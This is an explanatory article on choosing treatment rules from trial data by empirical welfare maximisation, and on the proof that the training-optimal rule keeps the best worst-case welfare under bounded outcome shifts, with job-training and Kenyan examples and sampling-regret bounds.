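# Do rules that maximise welfare in training data stay optimal when outcomes shift?

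## Choosing a treatment rule from data, and how the population can change

A treatment rule determines whether a person is treated, based on their observed characteristics. Employment agencies use such rules to fill training courses, doctors to refer patients for surgery, and firms to send out discounts. The usual way to choose a rule from trial data is to pick the one that gives the highest average outcome in those data. This method assumes that the people the rule is later applied to will respond to treatment as the people in the trial did.

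A rule for assigning unemployed people to job training may stop being optimal when unemployment changes, because the effect of training may change too. Lechner and Wunsch (2006), in *Are Training Programs More Effective When Unemployment Is High?*, followed unemployed West Germans who entered training between 1986 and 1995. Unemployment was about 9% in the mid-1980s, fell to 6.3% in 1991 and rose to 8% in 1993. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment at the start of a course, the effect of training on the chance of having a job was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points larger, depending on how long afterwards they measured it. This relation persisted when they held fixed the trainees' characteristics, which had changed over the decade, and when they also held fixed the types and planned lengths of the courses. The evidence is observational and covers roughly one business cycle, so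 the causal reading is open to doubt, but *What Works?*, by Card, Kluve and Weber, also found across many evaluations that labour-market programmes are more likely to show positive effects in a recession.

Suppose an agency fits a rule to data from 1991 and applies it in 1993, after people's responses have changed in a way the agency could not foresee. Adjaho and Christensen (2022) proved in *Externally Valid Treatment Choice* that, for one natural measure of the size of the change, the rule that was best in the data is still best in the sense of having the highest guaranteed welfare. How useful the theorem is depends on what exactly changes and on what counts as a guarantee.

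### Potential outcomes, rules and welfare

Each person has two potential outcomes: Y₁, the outcome with treatment, and Y₀, the outcome without it. Only one of them ever comes to light, since nobody both takes a course and goes without it. X stands for the characteristics that the decision maker knows beforehand, such as years of schooling and last year's earnings. A population, for present purposes, is a joint distribution P of (X, Y₀, Y₁). The average treatment effect is the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ in that population. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean among people who share the characteristics x:

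Δ(x) = E_P[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

A rule τ sets τ(X) = 1 for people who are to receive treatment and τ(X) = 0 for the rest. Decision makers seldom have a free hand here. Budgets and the law rule out some rules, and an official may have to explain the chosen one to the people it turns away. The rule class is the set that remains, for instance all rules that put a threshold on schooling and another on earnings. The welfare of a rule is the average outcome that results from applying it:

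W(τ; P) = E_P[Y₁ τ(X) + Y₀ (1 − τ(X))]

Nothing in the formula limits it to money. A planner who dislikes inequality can let Y be a concave function of income, and one who minds the expense can subtract the cost of treatment from Y₁. Subtracting the welfare of treating no one gives the welfare gain:

V(τ; P) = W(τ; P) − E_P[Y₀] = E_P[Δ(X) τ(X)]

Within a single population, the two criteria rank rules identically because E_P[Y₀] is the same for every rule. Across several populations, the rankings can differ because E[Y₀] varies. The second expression also shows that the best unrestricted rule treats everyone for whom Δ(x) is at least zero. A restricted class may not contain that rule, in which case its best member treats some people who would lose from treatment or leaves out some who would gain.

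### Estimating welfare from a randomised trial

The National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment, shows how the estimation works. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, used data on its 11,204 adult applicants, two-thirds of whom had won access to training and job-search help by lottery. The outcome was their earnings over the next 30 months. To estimate a rule's value, one uses the applicants whose lottery result matched what the rule would have assigned them. Among people the rule would treat, the lottery winners' earnings give Y₁, and each winner counts as one and a half applicants because only two in three won. Among people the rule would leave untreated, the losers' earnings give Y₀, and each loser counts as three applicants because only one in three lost.

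In general, let D = 1 for a person who received treatment in the data, and let e(X) be the probability of treatment given characteristics, the propensity score. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate of welfare is

Wₙ(τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ Dᵢ τ(Xᵢ) / e(Xᵢ) + Yᵢ (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − τ(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

It works because people with characteristics x receive treatment with probability e(x), so the average of YD/e(X) over everyone with those characteristics is e(x) · E[Y₁ | x] / e(x), which equals E[Y₁ | x]. The untreated term works the same way. Both results require treatment in the data to be independent of the potential outcomes given X, and e(x) to stay away from 0 and 1. A randomised trial meets both conditions by design. With observational data, the analyst must argue that the independence condition holds and usually estimate e(x) too.

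In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), Manski considered a planner who must use trial data to allocate treatments. One of Manski's procedures divides people into a fixed set of cells and gives each cell whichever treatment had the higher sample average. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018, *Econometrica*) named empirical welfare maximisation and developed its general theory. This method extends Manski's procedure to other classes of rules by computing Wₙ for every rule in the class and choosing the rule with the highest value. For the job-training data, the estimated gains per applicant, relative to treating no one, were as follows.

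| Rule | Share treated | Gain | Share treated at a cost of $774 each | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| Best pair of thresholds | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear score | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Nonparametric regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The two regression rules come from a different procedure, which first estimates Δ(x) and then treats everyone with a positive estimate. Linear regression and the best linear score choose from the same class of rules, but regression gave higher prior earnings a positive weight, while welfare maximisation gave them a negative one. If the true effects are not linear, only welfare maximisation is sure to approach the best linear rule as the sample grows. The nonparametric rule has the largest estimated gain, but it treats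 scattered patches of the population, and Kitagawa and Tetenov doubt that a public agency could use it. The estimated gains are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the best linear score, after cost, of −$107 to $1,532.

### The link to classification

For a yes-or-no treatment, maximising Wₙ is the same problem as training a classifier with unequal penalties for its mistakes. Define for each person the score

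Γᵢ = Yᵢ Dᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ (1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

Collecting the terms in Wₙ that involve the rule gives Wₙ(τ) = c + (1/n) Σᵢ Γᵢ τ(Xᵢ), where c does not depend on τ. Now give person i the label Hᵢ = 1 if Γᵢ is positive and Hᵢ = 0 otherwise. If the rule agrees with the label, Γᵢ τ(Xᵢ) equals the larger of Γᵢ and 0; if it disagrees, the value is lower by exactly |Γᵢ|. Hence

Wₙ(τ) = c′ − (1/n) Σᵢ |Γᵢ| · 1{τ(Xᵢ) ≠ Hᵢ}

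with c′ another constant. The rule with the highest estimated welfare is the classifier with the lowest weighted error, and choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data is what machine learning calls empirical risk minimisation. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, give a derivation along these lines. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, use the same form with a more elaborate score, designed for data in which the analyst has to estimate e(x).

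Earnings are never negative, so every treated applicant with any earnings has the label 1 and every untreated one has the label 0. Hᵢ therefore records only the result of the lottery, and any information in the data about who benefits is in the weights. Adding a constant to everyone's outcome can change the chosen rule in a finite sample, so Kitagawa and Tetenov first subtract the sample mean from all outcomes. A treated applicant who earned less than average then counts as evidence against treating similar people.

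Weighted error is hard to minimise exactly, so software often minimises a smoother loss instead. Kitagawa and colleagues show that when the class of allowed rules may not contain the best unrestricted rule, the hinge loss used in support vector machines is the only common substitute that still leads to the best rule in the class. Even hinge loss can fail if the form of the classifier is restricted further. A guarantee for the welfare-maximising rule therefore does not automatically apply to every classifier trained on the same data.

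### Characteristic shifts and outcome shifts

The distribution of (X, Y₀, Y₁) consists of the distribution of characteristics and the distribution of potential outcomes among people with given characteristics. A characteristic shift changes only the first. For example, a policy tested in one school district may be applied in neighbouring districts where more pupils come from poor families, but pupils of any given background respond as they did in the trial. In an outcome shift, only the second changes, as when the same kinds of trainees take the same kinds of courses in a year of higher unemployment and benefit more.

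Shifts in characteristics are comparatively easy to handle. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that if Δ(x) is the same in both populations, so is the best unrestricted rule. The best rule in a restricted class can still differ, because the best compromise depends on how many people of each kind there are. To correct for this, researchers can weight each person in the sample by the ratio of the density of X in the target population to its density in the training population, then maximise welfare as before. This requires data on characteristics from the target population, but not on outcomes.

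Adjaho and Christensen list several causes of outcome shifts. Responses drift in the time between the trial and the policy. People in a trial also live under artificial conditions, and may respond differently under ordinary ones. A third cause is that a trial may record a test score when the policy maker cares about educational attainment as a whole. Each pupil has one pair of potential outcomes on the test and another in attainment; the training population contains the first pair and the target population the second. Even if the policy starts on the day the trial ends and covers the same pupils, with identical characteristics, the two populations still differ, and the whole difference is an outcome shift.

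Unlabelled data, meaning records of characteristics without outcomes, cannot reveal a shift in outcomes given characteristics. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a shift leaves the distribution of characteristics unchanged, whereas analysts can often estimate and correct for a shift in the characteristics themselves by observing them in the target population. One of its examples is advertising, where customers' behaviour changes while the customers stay largely the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example of two data sets whose characteristics follow the same normal distribution and which differ only in how the outcome depends on them. Tracking the model's explanations of its predictions does not expose the difference.

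Further assumptions can fill some of the gap. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows how to recover a target distribution without labels, but only under a model that restricts the form of the shift and requires, among other things, that the distributions of characteristics in the different classes be linearly independent. Treatment choice adds another difficulty, because before a programme starts in a new place, every outcome recorded there is an untreated outcome, Y₀. These records can show that untreated outcomes have changed, but they contain no information about Y₁, so they cannot show whom to treat.

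### Worst cases and regret

A decision maker who cannot observe the outcome shift can still suppose a limit to its size. Fix a radius ε and let the shift set contain every target population within distance ε of the training population. Adjaho and Christensen use the transport distance, which is roughly the average amount by which individual outcomes must move to turn one population into the other. The robust welfare of a rule is the lowest welfare it has anywhere in the shift set:

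RW(τ) = inf { W(τ; Q) : Q in the shift set }

The maximin criterion selects the rule for which this floor is highest. Welfare under that rule will not fall below the floor, whichever population in the set turns out to be the target. However, the criterion judges each rule only by the population where that rule does worst, even if that population is very unlikely.

Regret is the other common measure. It is how far a rule falls short of the best rule in its class, by a stated criterion in a stated population. Both the criterion and the population matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the shift set contains only the training population and one other, and the class contains two rules. Rule A has a welfare of 12 in the training population and 4 in the other, while rule B has 8 and 6. With ample data, empirical welfare maximisation selects A, and B's regret in the training population is 4.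 The maximin criterion selects B, because B's lowest welfare is 6 and A's is 4, so A has a robust-welfare regret of 2. Worst-case regret is the largest regret a rule has in any single population of the set. Minimising it selects A, because A's worst-case regret is 2 and B's is 4.

In this example, then, the training optimum is not the best rule under the maximin criterion. But the example uses a hand-picked set of shifts, and in the second population outcomes fall much more under A than under B. Adjaho and Christensen's theorem concerns a set that contains every outcome shift within the radius, including those that lower outcomes under B just as much.

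## Proof that the best rule survives bounded outcome shifts

Transport distance measures a shift by adding up individual movements. Suppose a person in the training population has characteristics X and potential outcomes Y₀ and Y₁, and the matching person in the target population has characteristics X̃ and outcomes Ỹ₀ and Ỹ₁. For outcome shifts, Adjaho and Christensen set the cost of this movement at

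|Y₀ − Ỹ₀| + |Y₁ − Ỹ₁| if X̃ = X, and infinity if X̃ ≠ X.

A worker whose earnings without training fall from 10 to 9, and whose earnings with training fall from 14 to 11, contributes 1 + 3 = 4.

Two populations do not come with a list of who matches whom. A coupling π is one way of matching them, a joint distribution of pairs in which one member has distribution P and the other has distribution Q. The transport distance is the average cost under the cheapest coupling:

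d(P, Q) = inf over π of E_π[cost]

If two people with the same characteristics swap outcomes, the population does not change and the distance is zero. If the distribution of characteristics differs between P and Q, every coupling has to match some people who differ in X, so the distance is infinite. A shift set with a finite radius ε therefore contains only outcome shifts.

The radius has the same units as the outcome, and it limits only how far outcomes move on average. With ε = 3, the set includes a population in which everyone's treated outcome falls by 3, and also one in which a tenth of the people lose 30 each and the rest lose nothing.

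### What the radius means

Proposition 2.1 connects the radius to a more familiar quantity. Write ATE(Q) for the average treatment effect in population Q. Over the shift set,

lowest ATE(Q) = ATE(P) − ε, and highest ATE(Q) = ATE(P) + ε.

One person's treatment effect, Y₁ − Y₀, can change by at most the change in Y₀ plus the change in Y₁. The cost is this sum, so the average effect cannot change by more than ε. Lowering everyone's Y₁ by ε has a cost equal to the radius and lowers the average effect by exactly ε, so the limit is tight. If outcomes have both a lowest and a highest possible value, the average effect also cannot fall below the lowest value minus the highest, or rise above the highest minus the lowest.

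The same limits apply to the average untreated outcome, which analysts can often observe. Adjaho and Christensen use this to suggest a radius for a business-training experiment among women who run small firms in rural Kenya. Untreated firms had average profits of about 1,467 Kenyan shillings one year after the training and 1,493 after three years, a rise of 13 a year. For a policy maker who acts four years after the experiment, they propose ε ≈ 50, a little under a third of the training's estimated effect of 157.

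A radius chosen in this way may be too small. Proposition 2.1 gives the largest change in the average effect at a given distance, but a population can lie far away and have the same average effect as before. If the effect of training rises by 10 for one half of the population and falls by 10 for the other half, and the halves differ in their observed characteristics, the average effect does not change but the distance is at least 10. The drift in an average is therefore the smallest radius that could contain the new population. Adjaho and Christensen write that a researcher need only commit to the maximum change in the average treatment effect, but setting ε from that change also requires assuming that gains and losses have not cancelled out. In the Kenyan example, the profits of untreated firms also provide no information about how Y₁ has drifted.

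### The theorem and an example

Call the potential outcome that a person gets under a rule the received outcome; welfare is its average. Let y_min be the lowest possible outcome, which is 0 for earnings and minus infinity for an outcome without a lower limit. Then, for every deterministic rule τ,

RW(τ) = max{ W(τ; P) − ε, y_min }

Adjaho and Christensen cover the case without a lower limit, where robust welfare is W − ε, in Proposition 3.1 of the November 2026 version of their paper, now called *Externally Valid Policy Choice*. Proposition B.2 gives the formula with the limit.

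Every rule loses the same amount of welfare, ε, until its welfare reaches the floor. If one rule has higher welfare than another in the training population, its robust welfare is therefore at least as high at any radius. So the best rule in the training population is also a best rule under the maximin criterion. This holds for any rule class, because the formula applies to each rule separately.

Take two groups of equal size. Without treatment, everyone has an outcome of 10. With treatment, the outcome is 14 in group 1 and 8 in group 2. No outcome can be below 0. There are four deterministic rules.

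| Rule | Welfare in training population | Robust welfare, ε = 3 | ε = 11 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat group 2 only | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 3 the differences between the rules are the same as in the training population. At ε = 11 three of the rules have reached the floor. At ε = 12 all four tie, which is the only reason the training optimum is still among the best rules.

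Ties of this kind occur only at a very large radius. Here the best rule reaches the floor only when ε equals its whole welfare, 12, while the average treatment effect is 1. For the Kenyan firms, a floor of zero doesn't matter at a radius of 50, because their profits averaged well over a thousand shillings.

An agency can choose a rule without knowing the radius ε, as long as the floor is out of reach. It needs ε to state how much welfare the chosen rule guarantees. The radius may be hard to estimate, as the Kenyan calibration showed, but an error in it changes the guaranteed welfare without changing which rule the agency should choose.

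### The proof

The proof shows that no population in the shift set can lower a rule's welfare by more than ε, and it gives an example of one that lowers it by exactly ε.

Take any population Q in the shift set and any coupling with a finite average cost. Matched people have the same characteristics, so a deterministic rule gives both members of a pair the same treatment. If that treatment is training, the received outcome changes from Y₁ to Ỹ₁; if not, it changes from Y₀ to Ỹ₀. Either way the fall in the received outcome is at most

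|Y₀ − Ỹ₀| + |Y₁ − Ỹ₁|,

because the change in the received outcome is one of these two terms and the other is never negative. Averaging over pairs gives W(τ; P) − W(τ; Q) ≤ E_π[cost]. This is true for every coupling, including those whose cost comes as close as one likes to the transport distance, so the fall in welfare is at most d(P, Q), and hence at most ε. Since no average can be below the lowest possible outcome either, robust welfare is at least max{W − ε, y_min}.

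For the other half, it helps to imagine an adversary who sees the rule and then picks the population where it does worst. The adversary gains nothing by lowering the treated outcome of a person who will go untreated, or the untreated outcome of a person who will get treatment. Such changes use up the radius without affecting welfare. If there is no lower limit, the adversary can lower each person's received outcome by ε and leave the other outcome alone:

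(X, Y₀, Y₁) becomes (X, Y₀, Y₁ − ε) if τ(X) = 1, and (X, Y₀ − ε, Y₁) if τ(X) = 0.

Each person moves by ε, so the new population is in the shift set, and welfare falls by ε.

With a floor this may be impossible, because some people may already have outcomes less than ε above it. Adjaho and Christensen then use a different population. Let Q₀ be the population in which every received outcome has fallen to y_min. Reaching it takes an average movement of W(τ; P) − y_min. If ε is at least that large, Q₀ is in the shift set and welfare is at the floor. If ε is smaller, the adversary moves only a random fraction of the people,

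w = ε / (W(τ; P) − y_min),

and leaves the rest as they were. The average movement is then w times W(τ; P) − y_min, which equals ε, and welfare falls by the same amount. The fraction w is the same at every value of X, so the distribution of characteristics does not change.

In the two-group example with ε = 3, the rule "group 1 only" gives outcomes of 14 in group 1 and 10 in group 2. Lowering every outcome by 3 gives 11 and 7, an average of 9. The version for outcomes with a floor sets w = 3/12, so a quarter of each group drops to 0 and the group averages become 10.5 and 7.5, which again average 9. The adversary could also lower only group 1's outcomes, from 14 to 8, and the average would still be 9. Each unit of movement lowers welfare by one unit whichever group it affects, so a rule usually has many worst populations.

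The version with a random fraction also shows that restricting the shift set to populations with possible outcomes would not raise robust welfare, even when outcomes can take only a few values. Suppose Y is 1 for people who have a job and 0 for those who do not, and that 60% of people have jobs under some rule. A uniform reduction of 0.05 would produce impossible outcomes, but the adversary can pick one person in twelve at random and leave the chosen people without work, which lowers employment to 55% and uses only the values 0 and 1.

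Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, uses a narrower shift set, in which the transport distance must stay within the radius separately at each value of the characteristics. The adversary can no longer shift one group less in order to shift another more. Adjaho and Christensen point out that this restriction makes no difference when outcomes have no lower limit, because the population in which every received outcome falls by ε belongs to both sets and is worst in both. With a floor, the two sets can rank rules differently. A group whose average is less than ε above the floor cannot lose the full ε, and under Kido's restriction the adversary cannot make up the difference by lowering other groups' outcomes further.

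### The same number from the dual problem

Adjaho and Christensen derive the lower bound by another route, through what optimisation theory calls the dual problem. In place of a fixed budget of movement, the adversary pays a price η for each unit moved and receives a credit of ηε. Because Q can be any population with the same characteristics, the adversary can choose new outcomes y₀ and y₁ for each person separately. The result is

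D(η) = E_P[ inf over y₀, y₁ of { y₁ τ(X) + y₀ (1 − τ(X)) + η|Y₀ − y₀| + η|Y₁ − y₁| } ] − ηε

Drawing the new outcomes at random would not help the adversary, because an average over several choices cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

For every η ≥ 0, D(η) is at most the robust welfare. If Q is in the shift set, then η·d(P, Q) ≤ ηε, so adding η·d(P, Q) and subtracting ηε cannot raise the total above W(τ; Q). The η that maximises D(η) gives the best lower bound.

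At a price of 1 or more, moving an outcome costs at least as much as it takes away. The adversary leaves everyone alone, and D(η) = W(τ; P) − ηε, which is largest at η = 1, where it equals W(τ; P) − ε. At a price below 1, each unit of reduction costs less than it takes away, so the adversary pushes every received outcome down to the floor. That gives

D(η) = (1 − η) y_min + η (W(τ; P) − ε),

a weighted average of the floor and W(τ; P) − ε. Without a floor it is minus infinity. The highest value over all prices is therefore max{W(τ; P) − ε, y_min}, in agreement with the direct argument.

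For "group 1 only" at ε = 3, D(η) is 9η up to a price of 1 and 12 − 3η after that, so its maximum is 9, at a price of 1. If ε were 13, D(η) would be −η up to a price of 1 and even lower at higher prices, so its maximum would be 0, at a price of zero.

The dual is a general tool. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) describes how Blanchet and Murthy (2019) used the same duality to find the highest and lowest probabilities within a given transport distance. The direct argument is shorter when only outcomes shift. The dual is more useful when characteristics can shift too, because the adversary can then reduce welfare by changing either one, and the reduction is no longer the same for every rule.

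The guide also presents the criterion as protection against wrong assumptions about how the two potential outcomes are jointly distributed. Whether the people who would earn most with training would also earn most without it cannot be learned from a trial. The transport distance depends on this joint distribution because it compares pairs (Y₀, Y₁). Robust welfare does not, because it depends on P only through W(τ; P), which contains one outcome per person and can be estimated from a randomised trial.

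### A version that penalises large movements

The cost so far treats one person who loses 30 like ten people who lose 3 each. A planner may think small changes across the board more plausible than the ruin of a few. The transport distance of order 2 reflects this by squaring the movements:

d₂(P, Q) = inf over π of ( E_π[ (Y₀ − Ỹ₀)² + (Y₁ − Ỹ₁)² ] )^(1/2),

again with an infinite cost for any change in characteristics. Adjaho and Christensen proved in earlier versions, as Proposition A.1, that robust welfare is still W(τ; P) − ε under this distance, provided that outcomes can take any real value and have finite second moments. The latest version extends the result to every order p ≥ 1, as Proposition C.1.

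The average size of a set of movements never exceeds the square root of their average square, so welfare can fall by at most ε. Lowering every received outcome by exactly ε reaches that limit. In the dual problem the adversary now pays η for each squared unit and chooses y to minimise y + η(Y − y)², where Y is the received outcome. The solution is y = Y − 1/(2η), a reduction that is the same for everyone. Substituting it gives

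D(η) = W(τ; P) − 1/(4η) − ηε²

This is largest at η = 1/(2ε), where each of the two subtractions equals ε/2.

The adversary now has to spread the damage evenly. In the two-group example, the population in which a quarter of each group drops to 0 is at an order-2 distance of about 6.1, so it is no longer within the radius of 3.

For the same reason, the order-2 result can fail when outcomes have a floor. Suppose everyone has an outcome of 10 without treatment, while treatment gives half the people 19 and the other half 0, and their characteristics don't predict who gets which. Treating no one yields an average of 10 and treating everyone yields 9.5. At an order-2 radius of 3 and a floor of 0, the adversary can lower every untreated outcome by 3, which leaves 7. If everyone gets treatment, half the people are already at the floor. The adversary can lower the others by about 4.2 each before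 reaching the radius, so average welfare falls by only 2.1, to about 7.4. Treating everyone now has the higher robust welfare. Under the order-1 distance, robust welfare is 7 for treating no one and 6.5 for treating everyone, so treating no one remains better, as in the training population. Earnings data often contain many zeros, so the choice between the two distances matters for such data.

### The best guarantee is not the best rule everywhere

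Different rules reach their lowest welfare in different populations, so the theorem does not imply that the training optimum remains the best choice in every target population. The two-group example provides a counterexample when ε = 3 and the received outcomes under "group 1 only" have fallen to 11 and 7. In group 1 the outcome is now 10 without treatment and 11 with it. In group 2 it is 7 without treatment and 8 with it, so treatment now helps both groups.

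| Rule | Robust welfare, ε = 3 | Welfare in this population |
|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 9 | 9 |
| Treat everyone | 8 | 9.5 |
| Treat no one | 7 | 8.5 |
| Treat group 2 only | 6 | 9 |

An agency that knew it was facing this population would treat everyone. But the agency does not know, and treating everyone would yield only 8 if the outcomes with treatment fell to 11 and 5 instead. "Group 1 only" yields at least 9 everywhere in the shift set.

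How far the population must move before another rule overtakes the training optimum depends on the optimum's lead. An outcome shift cannot change the difference between two rules for a person they treat alike. For a person they treat differently, the difference is plus or minus that person's treatment effect, which changes by at most the distance the person's outcomes move. A rule with a lead of G therefore remains optimal under every outcome shift with ε ≤ G. "Group 1 only" leads "treat everyone" by 1, so it remains the best of the four rules in every population within a radius of 1. Lowering the untreated outcome in group 2 by slightly more than 2, which falls just outside that radius, puts "treat everyone" ahead.

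The best rule's lead can be small in practice. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's job-training data, the best linear-score rule beat treating everyone by an estimated $251 before costs, so an average shift in outcomes slightly larger than that could reverse their order. If thresholds can vary continuously, the class usually contains rules with welfare arbitrarily close to the best, and then no positive radius keeps the best rule strictly ahead of all the others. The maximin result still holds in that case because it doesn't require a lead.

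### Conditions

In the abstract of the November 2026 version, Adjaho and Christensen claim robustness to "a certain class of shifts" in potential outcomes. The proof requires finite average outcomes and the following conditions.

- The rule is deterministic, so each person has a single received outcome and a unit of movement can lower welfare by a full unit. If a rule treats everyone with probability one half, lowering one potential outcome by a unit costs only half a unit of welfare.

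- Welfare is an average, in the same units as the distance. If Y is a concave function of income, the radius must refer to that function as well. If the radius is in money, an amount taken from a poor person lowers welfare more than the same amount taken from a rich one, and the loss depends on how much poverty each rule leaves.

- Characteristics stay fixed. Otherwise the adversary can move people across the boundary of a rule, so that they get the wrong treatment with no change in their potential outcomes. A known difference in characteristics is harmless: Adjaho and Christensen show that the same proof works with both welfare and distance reweighted to the target population.

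- Both potential outcomes are equally easy to move. This is a strong assumption when the status quo is familiar and the treatment is new. Suppose in the two-group example that untreated outcomes cannot change at all and treated outcomes can move by 3 on average. "Group 1 only" can then fall from 12 to 9, while treating no one yields 10 for certain, so the training optimum no longer has the best guarantee. The same thing happens when the planner judges rules by their welfare gain, because treating no one has a gain of zero in every population.

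- The shift set is the same for every rule. It would not be if a large training programme lowered the wages of the people it trained, or if people misreported their characteristics to qualify, a case that Adjaho and Christensen leave to work by Munro. If the radius depends on the rule, robust welfare is W(τ; P) − ε(τ), and a rule with lower welfare in the training data can come out ahead because less can go wrong with it.

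- The shift set contains every outcome shift within the radius. A decision maker who knows more about the cause of a shift can rule some populations out. Adjaho and Christensen say that a shift set built around a known cause, such as bias in who joined the trial, could give sharper results. But once the set leaves out populations that are bad for some rules and keeps those that are bad for others, the loss need not be equal across rules, as the two hand-picked populations in the earlier example showed.

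## What the proof guarantees for rules estimated from a sample

The theorem is about the rule with the highest welfare in the training population, and an agency with a finite sample cannot be sure which rule that is. It adopts the rule τ̂ with the highest estimated welfare. If τ* is the best rule in the class, τ̂ falls short of it by

r = W(τ*; P) − W(τ̂; P)

This is the regret of τ̂ in the training population. We call it "sampling regret" here because it arises from chance in the sample.

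### How quickly sampling regret shrinks

Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that under empirical welfare maximisation the sampling regret, averaged over all the samples the agency might have drawn, satisfies

E[r] ≤ C₁ · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

Here n is the sample size, C₁ is a constant that is the same in every application, and M is the width of the range in which outcomes lie. The overlap κ bounds the probability of treatment, which lies between κ and 1 − κ at every value of the characteristics. In the job-training lottery, κ is one third. When κ is small, a few people can dominate the estimate because the inverse-probability weights can be as large as 1/κ.

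The complexity of the rule class is v, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of people, with suitably chosen characteristics, whom the rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Rules of the form "treat if earnings are below c" have v = 1, because no such rule can treat only the richer of two people. Rules based on a linear score in two characteristics have v = 3, because a straight line can divide three points in all eight ways, unless they lie in a row, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. For decision trees, Athey and Wager derive a complexity bound that roughly doubles with each extra level and grows only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics.

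The proof starts from the fact that τ̂ has the highest estimate, so Wₙ(τ̂) ≥ Wₙ(τ*). If τ* is nevertheless better in the population, the estimate for τ̂ must be too high, or the estimate for τ* too low, or both. Hence

r ≤ 2 · sup over τ of |Wₙ(τ) − W(τ; P)|

For a single rule, the estimate is an average of n terms, each no larger than about M/κ, so this error is of order (M/κ)/√n. The largest error in a class of rules is bigger because, among many rules, some will look good by luck. The factor √v accounts for this.

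The bound holds however treatment effects vary with characteristics, and the class need not contain the best unrestricted rule, but the class must be limited. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, contrasts the bound with a theorem of Stoye's on a planner who may use any rule. If a characteristic is continuous, the lowest maximum regret that such a planner can achieve does not fall as the sample grows. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, explains that this is because no two people in the sample share the same value, and without some smoothness the outcomes at one value carry no information about the effect at a nearby value.

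Some restrictions on the rules still leave v infinite. For example, suppose that a rule which treats someone must also treat everyone who is both poorer and less schooled. In a group where poorer people always have more schooling, this requirement never applies, so the class includes a rule to treat any subset of the group and no one else in it, however large the group is. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) extends the approach to such classes by approximating them with a sequence of classes of finite VC dimension and penalising complexity.

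No other method can improve on the rate √(v/n) in every population. Kitagawa and Tetenov showed that when n ≥ 16v, for every method there is a population in which expected sampling regret is at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n). Their proof uses populations made up of v groups, each with a treatment effect of +γ or −γ, where γ is proportional to √(v/n). The sample contains about n/v people from each group, so the standard error of a group's estimated effect is as large as the effect itself, and the analyst will often get the sign wrong.

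In dollars, the two bounds are far apart. For the 11,204 job-training applicants and a linear score in schooling and earnings, √(v/n) is about 0.016. If earnings over the 30 months range from 0 to $60,000 (a round figure for illustration), the lower bound is $29 and the upper bound is C₁ times $2,900. The estimated gain from the best linear score was $1,408, so unless C₁ is well below one, the upper bound is too loose to reassure an agency. It is more useful for comparing sample sizes and classes of rules, since it halves when the data quadruple and doubles when the complexity of the class quadruples.

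Opocher stresses that a bound of this kind describes the procedure rather than the particular rule it produces. An unlucky sample can produce a rule that does worse than the average. But because r is never negative, the chance that it exceeds ten times its expected value is at most one in ten.

Sampling regret falls faster if few people have treatment effects close to zero. The margin condition makes this precise by requiring, for some positive α and η,

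Pr(|Δ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/η)^α for all t between 0 and η

If the class also contains the best unrestricted rule, expected sampling regret is at most of order (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), and Kitagawa and Tetenov again prove a lower bound with the same exponent. If the effect is linear in a uniformly distributed characteristic, α is 1 and the exponent is 2/3. A threshold that is off by a small distance h then misassigns a share h of people, whose effects are of order h, so the loss is of order h². With a hundred times the data, the bound falls by a factor of 10 without the condition, about 22 with α = 1, and nearly 100 when α is very large.

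For one fixed population, regret can fall faster than 1/√n under mild conditions, where n is the sample size. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, credit this result to Luedtke and Chambaz. It does not contradict the lower bound of order √(v/n), because the population in that bound becomes harder as n grows. Tetenov considers the margin results theoretically valuable, since they do not change which rule the analyst computes.

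### When treatment was not randomised

In observational data the analyst has to estimate e(x), and the bound Kitagawa and Tetenov obtain for that case generally shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Athey and Wager recover the √(v/n) rate by replacing the inverse-probability score with a doubly robust one:

Γ̂ᵢ = m̂₁(Xᵢ) − m̂₀(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / [ê(Xᵢ)(1 − ê(Xᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Dᵢ))

The functions m̂₁ and m̂₀ are regression predictions of the outcome with and without treatment, and m̂(Xᵢ, Dᵢ) is whichever matches person i's treatment status. The score is a predicted effect plus a weighted correction for the prediction's error. To keep a person's own outcome out of the prediction, the analyst splits the sample into parts and scores each part with models fitted to the other parts.

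The bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcome regression and the treatment probabilities. If each is off by about 0.1, the bias is of order 0.01, which equals 1/√n for a sample of 10,000 people. Each model's error therefore needs to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4) for the bias to shrink faster than 1/√n. Flexible machine-learning methods can achieve this under suitable regularity conditions.

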